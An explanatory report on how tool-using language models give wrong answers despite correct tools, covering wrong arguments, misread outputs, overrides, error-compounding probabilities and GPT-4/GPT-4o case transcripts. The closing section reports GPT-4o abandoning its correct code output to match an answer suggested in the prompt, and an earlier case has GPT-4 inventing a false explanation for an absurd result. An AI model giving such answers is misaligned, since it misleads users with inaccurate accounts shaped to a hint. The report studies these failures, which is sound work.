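# How language models get wrong answers from correct tools: wrong arguments, misread outputs and overridden results

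## How a model uses a tool, and the three places where it can fail

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Tool use gives the model access to other software as it writes, such as a calculator, a database, a code interpreter, or a proof assistant, which checks formal mathematical proofs. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments (the program's input values).

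The tools that models use are mostly dependable. A calculator does not get 1.05 cubed wrong, but a model using one can still give a wrong answer, because the model chooses what to enter, reads the result and writes the reply that the user sees. It can make a mistake at any of these three steps.

### Why models need tools

Language models are unreliable at exact arithmetic, and their knowledge of the world goes out of date. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested arithmetic by replacing one number in each question of GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model of that period, solved 65.6% of the original problems by reasoning in words, but less than a quarter of the altered ones. In 16 of the 25 cases that the researchers examined, the model's reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large number,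 which suggests that the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan. Models have improved a great deal since, but in *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) still count precise computation among the weak points of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

A model cannot correct outdated knowledge on its own, because its training stops at some date. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of asking who the president is today, which a model will struggle to answer unless it can run a search.

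Early systems gave the model little chance to spoil a tool's result. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, software evaluated the calculations that the model wrote between double angle brackets and inserted each result in place of whatever the model would have written there. Gao and colleagues had the model write a whole program, which a Python interpreter ran once, and the value it returned was the answer. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to place calls in the middle of prose and to carry on writing after the result. Later projects such as *ReTool* (2025) add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics problems with a code interpreter and training strengthens the habits that lead to right answers. These later designs made tools far more flexible, but they also left the model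 to write the final answer after the tool had returned its result.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a user borrows $10,000 at 5% a year, compounded annually, and will repay everything after three years. The user asks a model for the total interest. A developer has connected the model to a program, `loan_schedule`, which takes the sum borrowed, the annual rate as a decimal fraction and the number of years. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool use into five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes essentially the same loop.

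1. The developer's application sends the model the question, together with a description of each available tool and its inputs.
2. The model writes a call in a fixed format. Here the call amounts to `loan_schedule(principal=10000, annual_rate=0.05, years=3)`.
3. The application runs the program with those arguments. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The application adds the output to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
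5. The model continues from this longer text, either with another call or with its final answer.

For the loan, the text that comes back in step 4 might look like this:

| Year | Interest added ($) | Balance at year's end ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.00 | 10,500.00 |
| 2 | 525.00 | 11,025.00 |
| 3 | 551.25 | 11,576.25 |
| Total | 1,576.25 | |

The right answer is therefore $1,576.25, and a model will often give it, but nothing in the design forces it to. The table is more text for the model to condition on, like the user's question or the model's own earlier sentences. The OpenAI guide tells developers that the result should typically be a string of characters, and that the model "will interpret that string as needed".

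Xu and colleagues put the loop into notation that makes this easy to see. Let *Q* be the question and *T* the record of the run so far. In each round the model *M* produces some reasoning *r* and some code *c*, and the outside environment *E* runs the code and returns an output *o*:

(*r*, *c*) ~ *M*(*Q*, *T*)  and  *o* = *E*(*c*)

The sign ~ means that the model samples its text from a probability distribution, while the equals sign means that the code determines the output. Each round adds its reasoning, code and output to the record. After the last round, the model samples the final answer, as it does all its text, given *Q* and the record. A correct *o* in the record can make the correct answer much more probable, but no line of the procedure sets the answer equal to *o*.

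Even the forced calculator of 2021 had this gap. In a GSM8K example that *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces, the number of clips a seller sold appears first in brackets, as 48/2=24, and then again as 24 in the plain sentence. The software guaranteed only the bracketed result, and the model wrote the number in the sentence itself. Newer training prompts openly describe a looser arrangement. The ReTool prompt, which *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reprints, tells the model that outputs can come back "to aid your reasoning".

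### What it means for a tool to be correct

An oracle here is a tool whose output is correct for the input it received. In the notation above, *E* takes only *c* as input, not the user's question *Q*, so the output can be correct for *c* but irrelevant to *Q*.

Schick and colleagues give an example from the data they built for Toolformer. A medical text reported that 85 patients (23%) reached hospital alive and went on to a ward, and the model proposed a calculator call that divided 85 by 23. The calculator returned 3.70. The division is correct, but the result, patients per percentage point, is useless. This call scored just below zero on their filter, which kept only calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. Their calculator also rounded to two decimal places. If a model had used it to turn the loan's 5% into a monthly rate, dividing 0.05 by 12 would have returned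 0.00. That is the correct output for this calculator, but it would wipe out the interest. Proof assistants have the same limit, since a valid proof of a formal statement is no help if the statement differs from the intended theorem.

### Three ways to get the loan wrong

**Wrong argument.** The question gives the rate as 5%, the program takes it as a decimal (0.05), and the model passes 5. The program then computes a loan at 500% a year and returns total interest of $2,150,000, which is correct for that rate. A reader would notice that error, but would be less likely to notice if the model had passed two years instead of three, since the total would be a plausible $1,025.00. The same thing can happen when the model writes its own code: a line that multiplies 10,000 by 0.05 by 3 returns 1,500 because it leaves out interest on interest. PAL isolates this failure fairly well. The interpreter's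 result was the answer, so the model could neither misread nor replace it, yet the system missed 28% of the original GSM8K problems, presumably almost always because the program was wrong.

In a **misreading**, the call and the table are both right, but the model takes a number one line or one column away from the correct one. It might report $551.25, which is the interest for the third year alone, or $11,576.25, which is the whole debt.

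**Override.** The call and the table are again right, but the model answers $1,500. Three times 5% of 10,000 is 1,500, so this is a likely closed-book answer, one the model would give without the tool. In a real case shown by Xu and colleagues, the problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model's code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

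Published classifications do not always separate overrides from other failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, describes a scheme for web-service tools that has classes for bad invocation, bad input, failed execution and misinterpreted output, but none for output that the model understood and then dropped. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has a label for results that the model ignores, but one of the checks behind it is whether the final answer leaves out the value that the tool returned. A check of that kind would catch both $551.25 (a misreading) and $1,500 (an override).

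The final answer alone may not show which step failed. A user who receives the answer $1,500 cannot tell whether the model ignored a correct table or ran code with the wrong formula and copied the result accurately. To find out, someone has to read the trace, the full record of the run, which includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer.

Always copying the tool's output would prevent overrides, but it would also commit the model to the $2,150,000. Rejecting a result is sensible when the argument was wrong, and the freedom to do so also makes overrides possible. Schick and colleagues suggested that a few unhelpful calls in the training data could be useful because they teach the model not to follow every result blindly. Models can also accept results they should reject. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a broken calculator and found that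 they tended to copy its false results, an error known as over-adoption.

### Silent and loud errors

None of the three loan failures produces an error message, unlike the failures that developers see most easily. If the model had left out the number of years, the application could have returned a line such as "Error: Missing required 'years' parameter", similar to the examples in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The application can also flag the result as an error, and according to Anthropic its Claude models will then retry two or three times with corrections before they apologise to the user. Sun and colleagues give a similar case, in which a model types 15 x 58 into a calculator that only accepts 15 * 58. Errors like these give the model a second chance and a fairly clear hint about what to change.

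Entering a loan rate of 5 instead of 0.05 is a silent error, because the tool returns a normal-looking output for the wrong input. Sun and colleagues use "silent" mainly for mistakes by the tool itself, but they also point out that well-formed inputs with the wrong content can produce errors that pass unnoticed into later steps. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a strict mode, which guarantees that a call matches the declared format. This rules out missing values and values of the wrong type, but it doesn't catch the loan error, because 5 and 0.05 are both numbers. Unless the programmer made the tool reject rates above 1, the call goes through. Misreadings and overrides are silent because they happen after the tool has finished, when no program in the ordinary loop is left to check for them.

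Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, offers some evidence that models notice fewer faults when a tool returns no error message, even though they can read the output themselves. The evidence comes from tools with deliberate faults rather than from tools that work. The six models tested treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so their real sensitivity to a quiet fault is probably lower than 58.8% suggests. A wrong argument may well be harder to notice than Kraishan's altered values, since the output is correct for the call that was made. The developer would also find it hard to notice, because the log shows a successful call in all three versions of the loan, and in a longer task the wrong number may already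 have gone into the next call.

Researchers can count wrong arguments with benchmarks that have an answer key for each call, and misreadings with reading tests that supply a correct output. They can count overrides with planted conflicts, in which they choose an output that contradicts the model's closed-book answer. Case reports and audits of traces can reveal any of the three failures in ordinary runs, but someone has to judge where each run went wrong. Researchers also study the model's internals to look for causes, and they test remedies by counting how many errors a change removes.

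## What probability says about a correct tool inside a fallible loop

A model has some rate of success at each of three steps (calling the tool, reading its output and giving the final answer). Basic probability shows how those rates combine, and when the model is more likely to be right if it rejects the output of a tool that never makes a mistake.

### One call, then five

Take some invented rates. A model writes the right argument in 95% of its calls. When the argument is right, the model reads the output correctly 97% of the time, and when it has read a correct output, it keeps that value in its answer 96% of the time. The tool itself never fails. The chance that one call leads to the right answer is then

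0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.885

so the user gets a wrong answer roughly one time in nine. The multiplication doesn't require the three steps to be independent, because each rate counts only the cases in which the earlier steps went well. It does leave out lucky escapes, in which the model passes a wrong argument, discards the output and answers correctly from memory. If that happened after half of the wrong calls, accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

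If a task needs five such calls and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is 0.885⁵, or about 54%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ, which falls to a level *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At the rates above, the chance drops below one half at the sixth call. If the model succeeded 99% of the time at each of the three stages, the chance would stay above one half until the 23rd call.

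### What retries recover

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two fifths of the wrong arguments are loud errors, and that the model retries and repairs every one. The rate of right arguments then rises from 95% to 97%, and the chance of five successes in a row rises from 54% to 60%. The other three fifths are silent and prompt no retry. Removing those too would raise the chance of five successes to 70%, and the remaining failures would come from misreadings and overrides.

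Silent errors may be a much larger share than that in practice. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to solve arithmetic word problems in prose, in Python, or in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. For the Python and Lean copies, as in PAL, the program's output was the answer. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, every Python program ran, but 25 returned a wrong number. A retry triggered by error messages would have corrected none of those. With a much smaller Qwen3 model, the accuracy of the Lean programs fell from 86.5% to 44.0% as the problems grew from two operations to four, while the share of programs that ran fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%. At four operations, failed runs account for less than 4 of the 56 percentage points of error.

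*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) likewise attributes most errors on its code prompts to programs that ran successfully. But that share depends on the model and the set-up. In *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a disproportionate number of failures from breaking the required code-only format. Software can detect such failures, so retries should help more with them.

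A developer could also have the model write the call several times, whether or not an error appears, and take the most common result. This helps with random slips, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling can leave a systematic error unchanged. For example, if the model reads "compounded annually" as simple interest every time, all the programs will return $1,500. *ExeCRE* (2026), a study of code generation, includes a case in which a majority vote fails because wrong programs agree with each other.

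### How errors spread from one call to the next

The formula *p*ᵗ assumes that each step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, but their own experiments contradict the constant chance of success. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with integers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The lookup stands in for a tool call, though no outside program ran. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

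To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the scoring judged only the latest update, not the earlier total. Larger models showed the same effect. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. So *p*ᵗ is probably too optimistic for models that answer directly, but this objection applies less to reasoning models.

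*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of real calls. Each tool turned one integer into another by a formula with hidden constants. The model had to choose the next tool based on whether the current integer was odd or even, and pass that integer to it. The researchers scored every call twice, once after a history they had made correct and once after the model's own history. In six-call tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made the right call 57.2% of the time after a correct history, but 17.9% of the time after its own. By this measure, its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by 69%. The reduction was 68% for a second small model, allam-2-7b. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so it had none to propagate.

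The measured loss of 69% is close to what you would expect from multiplying the success rates of the individual calls. If each call succeeded 57.2% of the time and no chain ever recovered, the average success rate over six steps would be 21.5%, a loss of 62%. That is within the study's interval for the measured loss, 61% to 77%.

This match supports the formula less than it appears to, because the scoring guaranteed most of it. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a single reference path. After a mistake, a model had a different integer from the one on that path, and it couldn't work out the reference values because it was never shown the constants. None of the 869 calls that followed a mistake counted as correct. A model that reasoned perfectly after its mistake would have scored zero on those later calls, just like one that kept making mistakes, so a benchmark of this design cannot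 test whether models recover.

The researchers then rescored the stored transcripts, giving credit for any call that continued correctly from the integer the model held, even if that integer was wrong. Under this scoring, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for allam-2-7b, with wide intervals (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%). Most of the original loss therefore came from the model already holding a wrong integer, and a smaller part from worse decisions after a mistake. The tasks are artificial, and all 389 errors made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool; the models never miscopied the integer. In ordinary work, a model may also notice that a value is absurd and go back, which would make *p*ᵗ too low an estimate.

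Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) appear to reach a much more comforting conclusion in their formal analysis, *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. For calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, they give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1, based on missing or incorrect facts and on differences in meaning from the correct facts. They then add up the scores over *T* calls and prove that the total stays within a margin of order √*T* around its expected value, which grows at most linearly. They conclude that this rules out exponential failure.

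The linear growth follows from the definition, since a sum of *T* numbers that never exceed 1 cannot exceed *T*. The chance of a flawless run can still fall exponentially. In the invented example, the expected number of failed calls doubles from about 0.6 in five calls to 1.2 in ten, while the chance of no failure drops from 54% to 29%. If a task needs every call to be right, the chance of no failure is the relevant measure.

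The √*T* margin depends on a more substantial assumption, that the influence of one response on later ones fades exponentially. Fan and colleagues checked this in experiments where they set the strength of the link between successive queries. Their fitted decay rates, 0.68 to 0.71, are close to the 0.7 they had put in, so the check gives little evidence about other tasks. Cai and colleagues describe the general case with the equation *e*ₜ₊₁ = *J*ₜ*e*ₜ + *ε*ₜ, which they offer as a way of thinking rather than an empirical law. Here *e*ₜ is the error after step *t*, *ε*ₜ is any new error, and *J*ₜ determines how much of the old error carries over. If *J*ₜ is a single number between 0 and 1, old errors shrink. That seems plausible for loosely related factual lookups, but much less so for a calculation in which each call takes the previous output as its input, as when a wrong loan balance is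 used to calculate next year's interest.

### When a model should override a perfect tool

So far this report has counted an override as a failure. But during a task, the only evidence about whether a tool call was right is its output and perhaps a closed-book answer that differs from it.

Let *c* now stand for the chance that the call correctly expresses the user's question, and *m* for the chance that the closed-book answer is right. The tool is perfect and the model reads its output correctly. Three assumptions simplify the calculation: the two events are independent, a wrong call never happens to return the right answer, and two wrong answers are never the same. This leaves four possibilities, shown here for two invented pairs of values for *c* and *m*.

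| Call | Closed-book answer | Probability | *c* = 0.9, *m* = 0.6 | *c* = 0.7, *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *cm* | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Right | Wrong | *c*(1 − *m*) | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *c*)*m* | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*) | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The two answers agree only when both are right, so a disagreement leaves the other three rows. The tool's answer is the better bet when *c*(1 − *m*) is greater than (1 − *c*)*m*. The term −*cm* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *c* > *m*. The chance that the tool's answer is right, given a disagreement, is

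*c*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *cm*)

With *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.6, the tool's result is right in 0.36/0.46, or about 78%, of disagreements, so the model should follow it. With *c* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.9, the tool's result is right in 0.07/0.37, or about 19%, of disagreements, while the closed-book answer is right in 73%. The model should then override the tool, even though the tool has never made an error, because the tool's reliability doesn't make the model's call any more likely to be correct. This could happen when a question is easy but the model has to translate it into an unfamiliar query language.

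The comparison can come out very differently with the same kind of tool. On Liu and Ran's six-digit problems, *c* was 0.95 in Python and the model that worked in prose was right only 38% of the time, so following the program was better. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, found almost no gap on the easier school problems of GSM8K. The spring 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 79.2% of them by writing a program and 80.8% by reasoning in words.

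Averages like these are only a starting point, because the decision depends on *c* and *m* for the individual question. Zhao and colleagues showed the model both of its solutions when the answers differed and asked it to choose. When exactly one was right, ChatGPT chose correctly 60% of the time and GPT-4 73%. By the paper's accuracy figures, always choosing the worded solution, which had the slightly higher average accuracy, would have been right about 54% and 55% of the time, respectively. The models' choices therefore reflected some useful information about individual questions, but irrelevant details also affected them. Codex picked the worded solution 72% of the time when that solution came first in the prompt and 17% when it came second. Xu and colleagues later used the model's confidence in its code as a rough estimate of *c*.

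### When the call and the closed-book answer share a mistake

Independence is the least realistic of the three assumptions because the same model writes both the tool call and the closed-book answer. If it has misunderstood the problem, both will probably be wrong.

The rule holds however strongly the errors are linked. Cases where both answers are right count toward both the tool's overall success rate and the closed-book rate, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves the share of cases where only the tool's answer is right minus the share where only the closed-book answer is. If the tool's answers are right more often overall, this difference is positive, so when the two answers disagree, the tool's is right more often than the closed-book one. The same argument covers wrong calls that return the right answer by luck, as when a model enters 2 × 2 instead of 2 + 2, provided that *c*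 counts them as successes.

Dependence between the tool's answer and the model's does change the odds that the tool, rather than the model, is right. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had six models write programs for 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Python ran each program, and the model also worked through the same code by writing out the steps. Python's answers were right 48.84% of the time and the model's 17.37%. Only Python was right in 33.08% of cases, and only the model in 1.61%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. If the two answers had been independent, the ratio would have been between 4 and 5 to 1. The dependence is unusually strong here because both answers came from the same program, and a faulty program rarely leads to a correct answer by either route. An answer the model reached without the program would have more chances to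 be right when the tool call is wrong.

The independence assumption misleads most when the two answers agree. Under the three assumptions, matching answers are always correct. But if the model misunderstands 5% of problems and gives the same wrong answer to those by both routes, with independent errors on the rest, matching answers are right about 92% of the time when *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.6. The tool's output alone is right 90% of the time, so agreement adds about two percentage points.

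A model's attempts in words and in code tend to fail on the same problems. According to Zhao and colleagues' figures for GSM8K, ChatGPT failed both ways on 10.6% of the problems, compared with the 4.0% expected if the errors were independent. For GPT-4 the figures are 2.9% and 0.3%. Attempts in two programming languages aren't independent either. In Liu and Ran's test, the Python programs failed to give a correct answer on 25 problems and the Lean programs on 27, with 11 problems in common. Chance would produce an overlap of between one and two. The model may have misunderstood the same problems in both attempts, but ambiguous questions, errors in the answer key or some problems being harder than the rest would produce the same pattern.

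These counts don't measure how often the two wrong answers were identical, which is when agreement is deceptive. Studies that compare different models, without tools, suggest that identical wrong answers can be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong. Multiple choice exaggerates the problem because it offers only a few wrong options, and two slips in a long calculation would rarely produce the same number. But a model that has misunderstood the loan as simple interest will get $1,500 with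 or without the calculator.

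## Case reports: what experts and developers found in transcripts

Some researchers and developers have read individual transcripts to learn what wrong calls look like and why the model failed to detect them, which a rate such as 5% wrong arguments doesn't show. They followed each problem from the question through the call and the output to the answer.

### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Python

For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2025) wrote 105 science and mathematics problems at high-school and college level. Between June and August 2023, they gave the problems to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with each of two tools. Wolfram Alpha combines mathematical software with large scientific and geographical databases, and accepts formulas or simple English. Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. In a blog post about the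 project, *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson calls it an adversarial collaboration because he was on leave at OpenAI and excited about language models, while Davis was often sceptical.

They prepared the questions and answers before either had used GPT-4 with these tools. They started a new chat for almost every problem, read every output in full and gave some partial credit.

| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter |
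|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical (Davis) | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free (Davis) | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated Numerical (Aaronson) | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Davis's numerical problems are deliberately laborious, such as finding the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury. Aaronson's are the kind that might come up in conversation, such as how big a black hole the Earth would make. The calculation-free problems have a fixed set of possible answers, so random guessing would score about 22.6 out of 53.

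Davis and Aaronson call the absolute scores meaningless in themselves, because a different choice of problems would have given different scores. The middle row is also weak evidence about Code Interpreter, because GPT-4 called it on only 3 of the 53 problems. GPT-4 used Wolfram Alpha much more often on those problems, without an obvious benefit. Twelve questions were about whether three cities on a map run clockwise or counterclockwise. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha for all twelve and got five right. When it had Code Interpreter instead, it never called it and got nine right. Twelve questions with two possible answers are too few to show that Wolfram Alpha did harm, but GPT-4 still had to make the final judgement about direction itself.

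### "Interface" failures

The main weakness Davis and Aaronson report is "interface failures," in which GPT-4 could not formulate a problem so that the tool would return a useful answer. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 was asked to sort historical events by date. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, failed every time and gave up, scoring zero, although it can give the date without any tool. With Code Interpreter, it sorted the same events from memory and scored 0.96.

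In other cases the tool returned a correct result that GPT-4 couldn't use. Wolfram Alpha gave one distance in metres when the question asked for astronomical units (multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and GPT-4 made eight calls without getting the conversion. Another result was a probability written as an exact fraction, with 1,521 digits in the numerator and 1,522 in the denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate its value and did not ask for a decimal.

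Failures like these probably weren't the main reason for the low scores, though they are easy to spot in a transcript. On the Arbitrary Numerical set with Wolfram Alpha, 23 of the 32 answers scored zero. Davis and Aaronson attribute 16 of those to a misunderstood problem or a wrong analysis, and three more to a wrong formula. The three answers that received partial credit were the ones where GPT-4 had a broadly correct method but then had trouble with the output, and together they lost three quarters of a point. Davis and Aaronson admit that their labels are rough, and the labels don't show whether GPT-4 sent each faulty calculation to the tool or did it alone. But most of the lost points seem to come from calculating the wrong thing, which a better connection between model and tool would not fix.

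GPT-4 also failed to use the tools when they would have helped. On a problem about compound interest over several years, it wrote a short loop with Wolfram Alpha and got the right answer. With Code Interpreter, which is just as suitable, it worked through the years in its own text instead of calling the tool and got the answer wrong. It also did all the sorting without the tools, and elsewhere it treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

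### An airplane at 66,728 kilometres

The annotated transcripts show that a working tool can accept a wrong argument unchallenged. In *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems*, Aaronson and Davis (2023) reproduce GPT-4's calls for a question about how high an airplane must fly before a passenger could notice 10 degrees of the Earth's curvature. Aaronson and Davis's own answer is 98.4 km.

GPT-4 chose the formula θ = 2 arcsin(*r* / (*r* + *h*)), where *r* is the Earth's radius and *h* the height. It rearranged this correctly and sent Wolfram Alpha the expression *r* / sin(θ/2) − *r*, with 6,371 km for the radius and 10 degrees for the angle. Wolfram Alpha returned a formula, −6371 + 6371 csc(π/36), rather than a number, so GPT-4 requested a numerical value and received 66,728.03. It answered that the airplane would have to fly at about 66,728 km and cautioned that the Earth is not a perfect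 sphere.

That height is more than ten times the Earth's radius. The formula is valid, but it gives the angle that the whole Earth fills in an observer's view. Wolfram Alpha had correctly calculated how far away you would have to be for the Earth to look 10 degrees wide. GPT-4 easily handled the unevaluated formula but didn't notice that it was for a different problem.

### A tunnel that saves no time

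Another of Aaronson's questions was how much time an airliner would save between New York and Tel Aviv if it could fly through a straight tunnel at its usual speed. The answer is about 50 minutes. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 looked up the surface distance and the Earth's diameter, calculated the tunnel's length and answered 49 minutes.

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 wrote a Python program that used the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points along the Earth's surface. GPT-4 named the result `distance_straight` and described it in a comment as the straight-line distance. Python returned about 9,115 km. GPT-4 had also put its own figure for the flight distance, 9,100 km, into the program, so the tunnel came out 15 km longer than the flight.

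GPT-4 called the result surprising but accepted it. It told the user that the tunnel would save virtually no time and that the straight path was slightly longer because the Earth bulges at the equator. That explanation is false whatever the Earth's shape, because no path over the surface can be shorter than a straight line. The program had already computed the angle, and one more step would have given a straight-line distance of about 8,357 km and a saving of about 50 minutes.

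The false explanation made this error harder to catch. A user who read only the final answer would see an odd result with a physical explanation, and both would seem more credible because the program had run successfully.

### An infinite answer that GPT-4 would not accept

Davis wrote a problem that asks for the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a bell curve around 2 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no negative values. Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, so a photon with almost no energy has an enormous wavelength. Such photons are extremely rare, because zero energy lies 200 standard deviations below the average. But the curve's height there is still above zero, which makes the average wavelength infinite. Davis warns in the problem that the answer is not physically plausible.

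According to Aaronson, GPT-4 set up an integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram Alpha, which reported that the integral did not converge. GPT-4 apologised for a mistake and tried again. It got the same result several times and apologised each time, but never suggested that the result might be correct. Davis and Aaronson gave it a score of 0.75 for a near miss.

GPT-4 had reason to doubt the result, because an integral that fails to converge often indicates a mistake in the set-up. But the result was correct, and GPT-4 was wrong to reject it. In another problem, it accepted a result that put an airplane at 66,728 km. The probability rule for when to override a tool is of little use to a model that cannot judge how good its own tool call was.

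### Impossible results and repeated errors

In *"Arbitrary Numerical" Science Problems*, Davis and Aaronson (2024) conclude that GPT-4 sometimes noticed a nonsensical output but had little ability to diagnose it. One problem involved a zinc block and a salt molecule with equal kinetic energy. With both tools, GPT-4 used the ordinary formula for kinetic energy when the problem needed Einstein's, and calculated that the molecule was moving tens of thousands of times faster than light. The version with Code Interpreter pointed out that this was impossible, but it suggested that the question contained a mistake and asked the user to check it.

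Asked how many total lunar eclipses took place between Jules Verne's death in 1905 and the first moon landing in 1969, GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha an expression meant to measure the length of a list of eclipses. The tool returned 1, and GPT-4 gave that as its answer. The correct number is 52. Davis and Aaronson could not explain the result. GPT-4 may have made up the function name in its call, `TotalLunarEclipse`. Wolfram's language leaves an unknown function as it stands and counts the items inside it, and here there was one. If so, the tool correctly reported the length of something that was not a list of eclipses, and GPT-4 got no error message.

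Error messages helped in some cases. When GPT-4 compared Stirling's approximation with the exact value of 10 factorial, three of its six calls to Wolfram Alpha failed, but it still reached the right answer. It failed on a harder problem about the antimatter needed to send the International Space Station to another star. Wolfram Alpha rejected a call because GPT-4 had used the name E, which Wolfram's language reserves for a mathematical constant. GPT-4 chose another name, then made the same mistake in the next calculation. The corrected calls ran but returned only formulas such as "c^2 m", apparently because Wolfram Alpha had not kept the values from earlier calls. Fixing the later calls would not have produced the right answer, because GPT-4 had not allowed for time dilation at the start.

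### How far the 2023 results carry over

Other tests from the same year gave very different success rates. Davis and Aaronson (2023) list three of them on their project's web page. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved all 13 problems in a set on introductory vector calculus and electromagnetism when the researchers took the most common answer from ten runs. With added self-checking, it solved 84.3% of MATH, a large collection of school competition problems. On college textbook problems, with interfaces the researchers built, success ranged from 19% to 70% depending on the subject. These results clearly depend heavily on the choice of problems and the number of attempts, so none of them is a general error rate for GPT-4 with a tool.

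A follow-up in September 2024 gave the same problems to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, but it could not repeat the original comparison between Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter because OpenAI had stopped supporting plug-ins that April. Models have also become much better at writing programs, and GPT-4's trouble with Wolfram Alpha's input format is now mostly of historical interest. The tunnel transcript is more relevant to current systems because the program in it ran without error.

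### GPT-4o under pressure from a suggested answer

Transcripts are more informative when researchers know what might have misled the model. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a hint such as "I think (A) is correct" could lead a model to argue for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. A later experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o tested whether running code would protect against this.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 500 multiple-choice questions based on MATH. It answered each one in words and by writing and running Python, with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. In the Python runs with a suggestion, the researchers expected GPT-4o to write spurious code that produced the suggested answer, write correct code and ignore its result, or write correct code and accept its result.

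| Method | Accuracy without a suggestion | Accuracy with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 88.2% | 83.0% |
| Writing and running Python | 95.8% | 90.7% |

Python made GPT-4o more accurate, but the suggestion lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points whether or not it had Python. In the Python runs, that was a net loss of about 25 correct answers. When the researchers read the runs in which GPT-4o had followed the suggestion, they usually found correct or mostly correct code and a final answer that contradicted it. They report one case where the code itself produced the suggested answer. They don't say how many times GPT-4o contradicted its code, so the experiment indicates which failure was more common but not the rate of either.

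In most of these cases GPT-4o went wrong while converting a decimal into a fraction. In one question, it had to find the probability of picking at least two of the top three geography students when choosing four from a class of 28. Its program correctly returned about 0.0452. The matching option was 37/819, but GPT-4o wrote that the decimal equalled 51/3448, the suggested answer. That fraction is about 0.0148, less than a third of the program's result. GPT-4o did the conversion itself, though one more line of Python would have exposed the error.

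This case could be a misreading or an override. It looks like bad arithmetic applied to a correct output, but the error produced exactly the suggested answer, which a random slip would rarely do. GPT-4o had probably settled on that answer and then made the output fit, though the transcript alone can't prove it.

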